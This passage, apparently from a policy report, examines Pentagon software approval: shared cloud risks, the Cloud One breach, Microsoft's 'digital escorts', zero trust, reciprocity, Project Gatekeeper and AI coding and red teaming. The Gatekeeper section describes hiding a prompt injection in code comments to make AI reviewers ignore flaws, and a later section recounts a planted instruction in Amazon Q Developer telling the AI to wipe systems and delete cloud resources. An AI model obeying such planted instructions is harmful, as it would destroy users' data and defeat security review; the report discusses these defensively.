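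Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud from which administrators create, change and shut down everything else. If that is right, they did not need to break into each application separately. It is still unclear which applications they could read or alter.

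The response disrupted programmes whether or not the hackers had accessed them. The Air Force paused moving back-office applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to applications already there, so staff could not install fixes for a new batch of serious flaws. A programme with its own servers could have installed them. Some users also lost their administrator rights. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted intrusions, but a record of repelled attacks is little evidence that none went unnoticed.

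### Microsoft's digital escorts

Programmes inherit weaknesses as well as safeguards from a shared platform, and may be unable to see the weaknesses. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had been helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud for the Department of Defense. The arrangement had existed for nearly a decade and covered data at impact levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations.

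The department's cloud rules required anyone with access to such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft relied on a global workforce, so it hired Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", to enter commands into the government's cloud for foreign engineers. An engineer in China would take on a repair request, meet an escort on a video call and send the escort the commands.

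Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica "we really can't tell" whether the work was malicious. Federal guidance on maintenance had called for technically qualified escorts, so the arrangement supplied escorts but often not the expertise they were supposed to have.

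Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also reviewed requests internally. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped to develop the arrangement, pointed to training and audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Matthew Erickson, a former engineer who had also worked on it, conceded that escorts would not recognise a harmful script with a harmless-sounding name, but thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no known attack through the escorts, but this is only modest reassurance because the escorts were the main people watching and often could not recognise an attack.

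Cost helped to create the problem. Indy Crowley, then a Microsoft manager, said defence officials had suggested hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley rejected this because it would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. A shared platform saves money partly by using the same engineers for many customers, and here that saving conflicted with a security rule.

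Much of the government did not know about the arrangement. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said, "I probably should have known about this." Microsoft said it had disclosed the use of escorts, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or its operations in China. An official who approved an application on that cloud would have relied on such documents, and could have checked all of the application's own controls without learning who maintained the servers. A low estimate of a platform's risk, such as the 1 per cent in the example, is therefore suspect if it comes from paperwork alone.

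If programmes had run dozens of separate systems, the problem might still have occurred, since many would have bought Microsoft's products anyway. But they probably would not all have used the same foreign support team, and an exposed programme could have changed its own arrangements. On a shared cloud, every customer had to wait for Microsoft or the department to act.

ProPublica reports that soon after the arrangement became public, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the department, and the defence secretary announced an audit. In September 2025 the department banned suppliers from using staff based in China on its computer systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Companies must also keep records of the maintenance that their foreign engineers perform, which means that some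 foreign engineers can still do such work. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts or engineers in other countries. The ban removes the most obvious danger, but an escort who cannot understand an engineer's commands is a poor safeguard whichever country the engineer works from.

### Isolation

The department can keep much of the saving from a platform and still avoid losing everything at once. One way is to run several copies. Suppose it divides the 20 programmes among four copies of the platform, each with five programmes, its own administrators and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach. The expected number of breached systems stays at 4 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.2, but a single breach now exposes only 5 systems. The chance of some breach rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The work increases because each copy has to carry out the 320 platform controls:

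4 × 320 + 20 × 80 = 2,880

That is 50 per cent more than with one platform, but still 64 per cent less than with separate systems. For programmes that would back each other up in a war, the increase seems worthwhile, as long as planners put the main system and its backup on different copies of the platform.

The copies are safer only if they can fail separately. If all four use the same container from Iron Bank, a flaw in that container is present in all four. If one administrator's account works on every copy, an attacker needs only that account to get into all of them. Shared update servers and maintenance teams create the same problem. Full independence would require different software and staff for each copy, which would remove much of the reason for sharing.

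Programmes on the same platform can also be isolated from each other with separate accounts and encryption keys, so that breaking into one application does not give access to the next. According to the Navy's digital programme office, Black Pearl comes in two versions: Party Barge, which many teams share, and Lighthouse, which is tailored to a particular programme. A team with a sensitive system can pay for more separation. But even strong isolation between applications may not help if an attacker gains the control plane, because administrators there can change how applications are isolated.

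### Zero trust

Zero trust is meant to limit how far an intruder can move by checking every user and device. Engineers also divide the network into small segments with checkpoints between them, a practice called micro-segmentation. An intruder who steals a mechanic's password may then be able to read the repair schedule but not reach the munitions records.

Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, describes how Lieutenant General Paul Stanton wants to use zero trust. Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks. A commander in the field might decide to accept risky data from a partner because it is needed for the fight. Stanton would allow this within the commander's own part of the network, but a security device would check the data before it entered the wider secret network, so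 that the commander did not impose the risk on everyone else.

Stanton also warned that such a network is difficult to operate, and that giving one to a headquarters without training its staff would not work. A badly set rule can let an intruder in or stop a soldier from getting urgent data. DISA is building the training at the same time as the network, so its staff will have little experience by the department's 2027 deadline.

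Zero trust also concentrates risk in a new place, the identity service. To check every request, the network needs reliable information on who each user is and what that user may do. DISA is responsible for providing this as a shared service up to the secret level by September 2027. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA calls the service the "gateway" for all later security decisions. Someone who controlled it might be able to pose as any user and pass every check. The current version has scattered directories and severe delays, and in November DISA was still looking for a company to prototype its replacement.

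Cloud One was breached after GovCon Wire had described it as meeting the department's zero trust requirements. Experts cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) concluded from the breach that zero trust needs continual updating. Public accounts do not show whether segmentation failed or whether it kept the hackers out of most applications, which would be a partial success.

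### Dependence on one vendor

Using several cloud companies can protect against one company's outage, price rise or security failure, but it provides a backup only if an application can run on a second cloud. Each company has its own login rules, databases and management tools, and an application that uses them heavily may take months to move. Cloud One had four vendors, but programmes still lost access to updates because the Air Force managed them through a common service.

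More vendors also mean more to secure. Fanelli argues against having many environments because a team that is expert in Amazon's settings may make mistakes with Oracle's. To respond faster to AI-driven attacks, DISA wants software to change network settings automatically, but Stanton argues that it cannot do so safely if every part of the network is different. However, a faulty automatic change would also spread faster through a uniform network. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

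A second vendor is therefore most valuable for the few functions that a headquarters cannot do without. The department could keep a simpler version of its map and messaging system on another company's cloud, with separate administrators and a recent copy of the data, and have units practise switching to it. Duplicating every application this way would cost too much, so less urgent ones, such as meeting-room booking, can stay offline until the main platform is working again.

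## How the Pentagon is trying to approve software faster

A shared platform leaves each programme with fewer controls to document, but an official still has to approve the rest. Since 2018 the department and Congress have tried to speed up approval by approving a team's way of working instead of each release, telling officials to reuse each other's assessments, setting deadlines, automating the collection of evidence, and letting companies test software before they have a contract. Hardly anyone has measured how much time these reforms save.

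### Continuous authorization

An ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) covers a system as it was when the official signed. In 2018 the Air Force software unit Kessel Run got an approval that, according to Carroll, instead covered its development pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release a program. Programmers could then release tested updates without a new authorization for each one.

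The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo to senior leaders, opened continuous authorization to the whole department. An authorizing official must show that the team monitors all its security controls, automatically where possible, and can respond to attacks in real time or close to it. Scanning and patching alone do not count as this kind of active defence. The team must also follow an approved design for "DevSecOps", in which developers, security staff and operators work together using automated tools.

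A continuous authorization has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it, for example after an incident caused by poor security practice. If that happens, the ordinary ATO stays in force, so the system does not have to shut down.

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, issued in 2024, requires a team to have a current authority to operate (ATO) with no findings rated "high" or "very high". Assessors examine the team's platform, procedures and staff training. Qualified outsiders must try to break into the development and operational environments within 90 days, and again every year. The team must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, and explain how it uses the list when someone discovers a new flaw.

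Suppose the team behind the Air Force's repair scheduler fixes a fault. The pipeline builds the new version, lists its components, scans it for known flaws and runs the security tests. If the results stay within agreed limits, the team can release the fix the same day. Monitoring software then watches the new version and can automatically shut down a suspicious container. A more serious problem can trigger a review, after which the department's chief information security officer may withdraw the continuous authorization.

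Continuous authorization works best when a team builds and runs its software on the same platform. The criteria describe the Forge, a software factory whose products run on Navy ships that each have their own authorization to operate (ATO). The factory needs agreements to pass software to the ships and get results back. The factory's own continuous authorization therefore does not determine when a ship can install an update.

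Continuous authorization shortens the wait for updates, including security fixes, but does not help a team get its first ATO. The monitoring is also hard. It has been formally required since 2014, but Carroll still counts it among the least consistently executed parts of the process. The DoD CIO has reported that the department was collecting data on software factories' costs and productivity, but there seems to be no public comparison of teams with and without continuous authorization.

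The approach also makes the pipeline a more attractive target. The SolarWinds hackers got hidden code into signed updates by tampering with the build. If passing the pipeline's tests is enough for release, someone who controls the pipeline can approve their own code. The Department of War's September 2026 software instruction requires the services to protect pipelines as critical infrastructure. It also requires periodic tests by independent government testers, no matter how much of the evidence is automated.

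If engineers retrain a detector every week, continuous authorization could replace 156 separate assessments over three years. But automated tests would catch a poisoned version only if they happened to cover the case the attacker chose.

Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2024) proposes dropping the term "cATO" and presents the approach as a better way to run the Risk Management Framework (RMF). Rise8's founder, Bryon Kroger, helped to start Kessel Run, so he knows the process well, but he also runs a company that benefits from this reform. According to Carroll's notes, the claim that civilians died while fixes waited for an ATO comes from a podcast interview with Kroger.

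### Reciprocity

Congress has pushed for reciprocity, in which one official accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. The defence act for fiscal 2023 established a "presumption of adequacy" for cloud services that had passed FedRAMP, the government's shared assessment programme, but only for unclassified ones. The act for fiscal 2025 told the military to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis from other parts of the military.

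The department's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) encourages officials to reuse existing security assessments and sends disputes to the chief information officer (CIO), but still calls for officials to give each system "careful consideration". Under the firmer 2026 instruction, shared platforms must produce standard evidence, such as scan results and records of how they built a program, and authorizing officials "will accept" it to avoid repeating assessments.

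Carroll, whose report the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published, gives three reasons why reciprocity has mostly failed:

- Officials require different controls and documents, even for similar missions and technology.
- It is hard to find an earlier assessment and judge whether it fits. Programmes cannot search each other's records, the original official has to approve access by hand, and the new team must then work out which controls apply to its own use.
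- Officials have no strong incentive to reuse an assessment.

Programmes therefore often start a new package and upload the old documents again, which Carroll calls "replication with extra steps". Better search tools would help with the second problem but not the others. An official who can find an Air Force package in seconds may still order a new assessment rather than take responsibility for a risk assessed by a stranger.

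Some caution is justified because a different setting can change the risk. A second official should have to examine only what differs.

Carroll wants the department to go much further. Under the proposal, an ATO from any military or intelligence official would let every service use the system, provided it met a published set of critical controls. A "no list" would exclude systems such as nuclear command networks, new fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines. The change would save the most time for products that several services want, like the drone swarm. However, it would also increase the incentive to shop around for a lenient official, because one official's approval would apply to every service. The published controls would have to be strict enough to prevent lenient approvals.

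There are no public figures on how often officials reuse assessments or how much time doing so saves. Without these figures, the department cannot tell whether the instruction's firmer wording has changed anything.

### Deadlines and appeals

Carroll considers Section 1521 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 the only reform so far that directly changes what officials are accountable for. According to Carroll, it requires time limits, a fast way to review and appeal delayed cases, and written reasons for delays. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on approvals, refusals and the qualifications of its staff.

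The Congressional Research Service describes the time limits as covering "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications", so the software on a drone may fall outside them. The limits also do not bind officials at the intelligence agencies.

An earlier House version of the provision left the CIO to set a time limit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. It would also have created a board to hear appeals. A single limit in law would suit some systems badly, but a department that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets.

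The effect of a 90-day limit depends on when the 90 days start. A company in an earlier example waited 15 months from contract to ATO, but the official had the complete package for only the last three. If the limit ran from receipt of the complete package, this case would count as roughly on time. An official could also restart the 90 days by returning the package for a missing document, or meet the deadline by refusing the ATO.

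The reports to Congress may be more useful than the limits, because they could provide the baseline that nobody has now. To do that, they would have to record when each company first asked for approval as well as when its paperwork was complete. No results are public yet.

Congress may also ask for faster approval of AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft, would have the department's AI office set up a framework to secure, authorize and deploy AI systems quickly on shared platforms. The final act may differ.

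### Automated evidence

Other reforms try to replace documents that people write by hand with evidence that software can produce and check.

In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then acting CIO, announced the Software Fast Track. Companies would submit software bills of materials and an outside assessment, and AI tools would check them. A product that passed would get a provisional ATO without waiting for a person to read the whole package. This would shorten the assessment and the official's review. But a list of components would not reveal a mistake in the company's own code.

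There seem to be no public figures on how many products the Fast Track has approved or how quickly. The procedures in the 2026 instruction do not mention the Fast Track by name, but they require much of the same evidence.

In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to move it away from the RMF's static checklists. It has five phases:

1. In the design phase, engineers build security into the system's architecture.
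2. In the build phase, they carry out that design as the system reaches its first usable version.
3. In the test phase, they test the system thoroughly before it becomes fully operational.
4. In the onboard phase, they turn on automated monitoring as the system goes into use.
5. In the operations phase, dashboards and alerts help staff to detect threats and respond quickly.

The construct also has ten tenets: automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring, DevSecOps, survival under cyber-attack, training, shared services and inheritance, real-time visibility of risk for those responsible, reciprocity, and assessments based on real threats. Most repeat earlier reforms. The emphasis on critical controls could make the most difference to a first approval, because a team might no longer have to meet several hundred controls before releasing anything.

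The Department of War's announcement includes no measured results. Carroll calls the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but considers it too new to judge. The construct seems best suited to applications that already fit a shared cloud platform.

This automation works only if different organisations' software can read the same documents. The standards body NIST has developed a format for this called the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). An ordinary package might explain how long the system keeps its logs in a paragraph of a Word document. OSCAL puts that information in a labelled field, where a program can find it, compare it with the requirement and copy it into another official's form.

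Carroll wants every official to require OSCAL. Some intelligence agencies already generate documents automatically, but in formats that other organisations may not be able to reuse. AI could translate between formats, but Carroll warns that the translations would become less accurate as officials' requirements diverged.

The 2026 instruction requires machine-readable evidence of what each piece of software on the department's networks contains, how its makers built it and how secure it is. The CIO will choose the formats. For new programs, the pipeline can record this evidence during the build. Producing it for a program from 1995 will be much harder if nobody has kept the original build tools, so the program's owner may have to ask for an exception.

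A common format saves clerical work, but two officials can read the same file and still disagree about the risk. Automation also does not seem to remove the need for staff. FedRAMP is automating its own reviews of unclassified cloud services, yet it names hiring and keeping enough people as its greatest risk.

### Testing before a contract

Some Army organisations would not talk to a company that had no authorisation to operate (ATO), but an ATO is hard to get without a government customer. Project Gatekeeper, which the Army opened on 23 October 2026, is meant to solve this problem.

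Under the Army's Project Gatekeeper, a company uploads its code to an isolated environment, where automated tools test it against the Army's standards and report what needs fixing. The company can do this before it has a contract or has answered a request for information. If a programme later wants the product, much of the vetting is already done. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, reports that the goal is to assess and accredit code in minutes instead of months, but the Army has not published any measured times.

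Gatekeeper may also improve security. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting CIO, said that without it, companies would send code by routes the Army did not know about.

At launch, Project Gatekeeper was not open to many of the companies it is meant to help. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, explains that users needed a Department of Defense access card, which a company new to defence is unlikely to have. The Army planned to let the public log in through a government sign-on service by mid-November. It also planned to add leading AI models to strengthen the security tools and help decide which flaws to fix first.

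Opening Gatekeeper to the public could let a hostile state submit malicious code through a company it had set up and use the feedback to change the code until it passed, much as an attacker can fool a model by querying it. Once AI models read the submissions, an attacker could also hide a prompt injection in a code comment to make them ignore a flaw. The Army could limit the number of submissions, check who is behind each company and withhold some of its tests, though withholding tests would make the feedback less useful to honest companies.

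Gatekeeper mainly shortens code testing. An authorizing official also has to approve the people and procedures, and an upload reveals little about those. Officials in other services can ask for their own evidence.

### Who gets approval faster

If Carroll is right that newcomers lose most of their time before the formal process starts, faster decisions will mainly help established teams. If a reform cut the official's decision to one day, the company that waited 15 months would still wait about 12, while an established team with its evidence ready would hardly wait at all.

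The public claims mostly fit this argument. Carroll cites a report that the Marine Corps's Operation StormBreaker made software delivery 17 times faster, but that figure doesn't show how much time was saved on approval alone. The criteria for continuous authorization also deliberately exclude newcomers.

One of Carroll's examples, Second Front, is less clear. It advertises an ATO in as little as 90 days to companies that use its platform, some of which are new to defence. That figure is a best case, and it comes from the company selling the service. Still, newcomers can apparently save time by paying for someone else's approved platform and experience, so access to an approved environment may matter more than how long a company has worked for the military.

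The evidence for where newcomers lose time is also thin, because it comes from practitioners' memories. They may remember months of unanswered emails better than an equally long wait in an official's queue. The argument is plausible, but nobody can yet say whether the early stages take half of a newcomer's time or three-quarters.

Carroll's main remedy is cheap enough to try anyway. The department would publish what each authorizing official is responsible for and which controls are critical, without naming individuals or revealing any system's weaknesses. Contracts could then specify the requirements from the start. If this halved the six months that the company in the example spent finding out what the official wanted, it would save three months, as much as making the official's decision instant.

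Newcomers would still face barriers outside the ATO process, such as getting personal security clearances for staff who work with secret data. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Defense Innovation Unit plan to speed up these clearances for start-ups.

### AI-written code and the review queue

AI is making software faster to write, but this helps little if approval takes most of the time. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that many defence agencies considered the ATO the longest step in developing and deploying software. If a team needs two months to write a program and 12 to get it approved, an AI that halves the writing time saves only one month out of 14.

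AI may even lengthen the wait for everyone. In the earlier queueing example, an office that could review 10 packages a month and received 8 took an average of half a month to deal with each. If AI helped teams submit a fifth more packages, the average would rise to two and a half months. But if AI also doubled the number the office could review, the average would fall to about three days. AI's effect on approval times therefore depends on whether it speeds up review as much as coding.

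According to a commentary on War on the Rocks, a defence website, small, uncrewed systems with lighter safety checks are likely to benefit most from AI coding, while crewed aircraft and ships fall behind. The commentary recommends isolated onboard environments where engineers can test new programs with read-only access to live data.

GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* cites a software lead at the Navy's Dahlgren centre, who said teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. If that is right, they review more than three lines for each one they keep. One official's estimate for one centre is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, and teams may reject code for being clumsy or unnecessary as well as insecure.

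Under the 2026 instruction, teams must test this code like any other and have a person approve changes critical to security or safety. Harper notes that the developers remain fully accountable for the result.

The department also restricts which AI services can be used to write its proprietary software. A service must meet the requirements in the 2025 AI tailoring guide and have formal approval. Its provider must guarantee by contract that it will not share the government's data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and officials must be able to audit the service's use. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for the department's developers, adds that code must meet the rules for the system it is intended for, even if the team writes it somewhere less sensitive. For example, code for a system at impact level 5 must meet that level's rules even if it is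 written at level 2.

These are reasonable precautions, as one recent attack shows. In July 2025 someone slipped a malicious instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding tool, according to another commentary on War on the Rocks. The instruction told the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. The tool had over 964,000 installations, and the bad version was available for two days. The attack did no damage only because the attacker had made a syntax error. Approving the tool would not necessarily have stopped the attack, because the instruction came in a genuine update.

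Human approval is the weakest part of the policy. Someone has to decide which changes are critical to security, and a dangerous change may look routine. Reviewers also have limited time. If AI triples the number of changes, a service can hire more of them, accept a longer queue or let them skim. Skimming is the easiest to hide, because the record will show that a person approved the change whether or not they read it carefully.

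### AI as a tester

AI can also do some of the review work. One practitioner told Carroll that AI now searches a project's records and drafts descriptions of how the system meets each control, which saves engineers a lot of typing. However, tidy paperwork is an even poorer sign of a careful team when any team can generate it in an hour. AI may also describe a safeguard that exists only in an old plan, so its drafts are much safer when software checks them against the running system.

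Carroll's most ambitious proposal is to have AI red teams test systems continuously, attacking them without warning during both development and use. Once a system met the critical controls, its programme would stop working through the rest as a checklist and would instead fix the flaws the AI agents found, starting with the most dangerous. Programmes would have to budget for this testing, and staff who now check documents would learn to supervise the agents.

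Claude Mythos Preview's success against a simulated network makes this more realistic than it was a few years ago. Frequent testing is valuable in itself, because a flaw can go undetected for months between yearly assessments, but there are too few human red teams to test every system that often.

Carroll acknowledges several risks, including automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it, and the chance that the AI will raise false alarms or miss real flaws. Carroll replies that many assessors already fill in checklists for technology they do not understand. That comparison is fair for a single system, but different assessors make different mistakes, while one AI tester used everywhere would probably miss the same kind of flaw in every system. If the same model also wrote the code, it might be especially likely to overlook its own errors. The department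 could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and having human teams retest a random sample of systems.

An attack also tests only some of the controls. It can reveal a weak password, but it may not show whether the backups work, whether staff know what to do after a breach or whether the training data is sound. Programmes would still need to check these in other ways. An agent that attacks a live system can also crash it, so the riskier tests should be run on a copy.

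The most serious danger comes from a related proposal for "AI reciprocity agents", which would search security records across the federal government, collect new assessments and pass them to each system's red team. If someone found a flaw in a cloud service, the red teams for all the systems on that service could quickly check whether their own system was exposed. But anyone who took control of an agent could also see every system's known weaknesses. Spies have already sought this kind of information, as in the break-in at F5.

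Part of this danger exists today, because eMASS already holds many of the department's approval records. The agent would add a single account that could read both eMASS and the separate records of the intelligence agencies and FedRAMP. Carroll therefore recommends disguising the names of systems and units, having people check what leaves the store, and attacking the agent to find its weaknesses. The first trial would use only unclassified systems of low importance, and nuclear command systems would never be included.

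The department could begin automated testing without such an agent. Each programme could run its own AI red team and keep the findings to itself, so that anyone who stole them would learn the weaknesses of only one system. Programmes would hear about flaws in shared services more slowly, but the companies that run those services could warn their customers directly.
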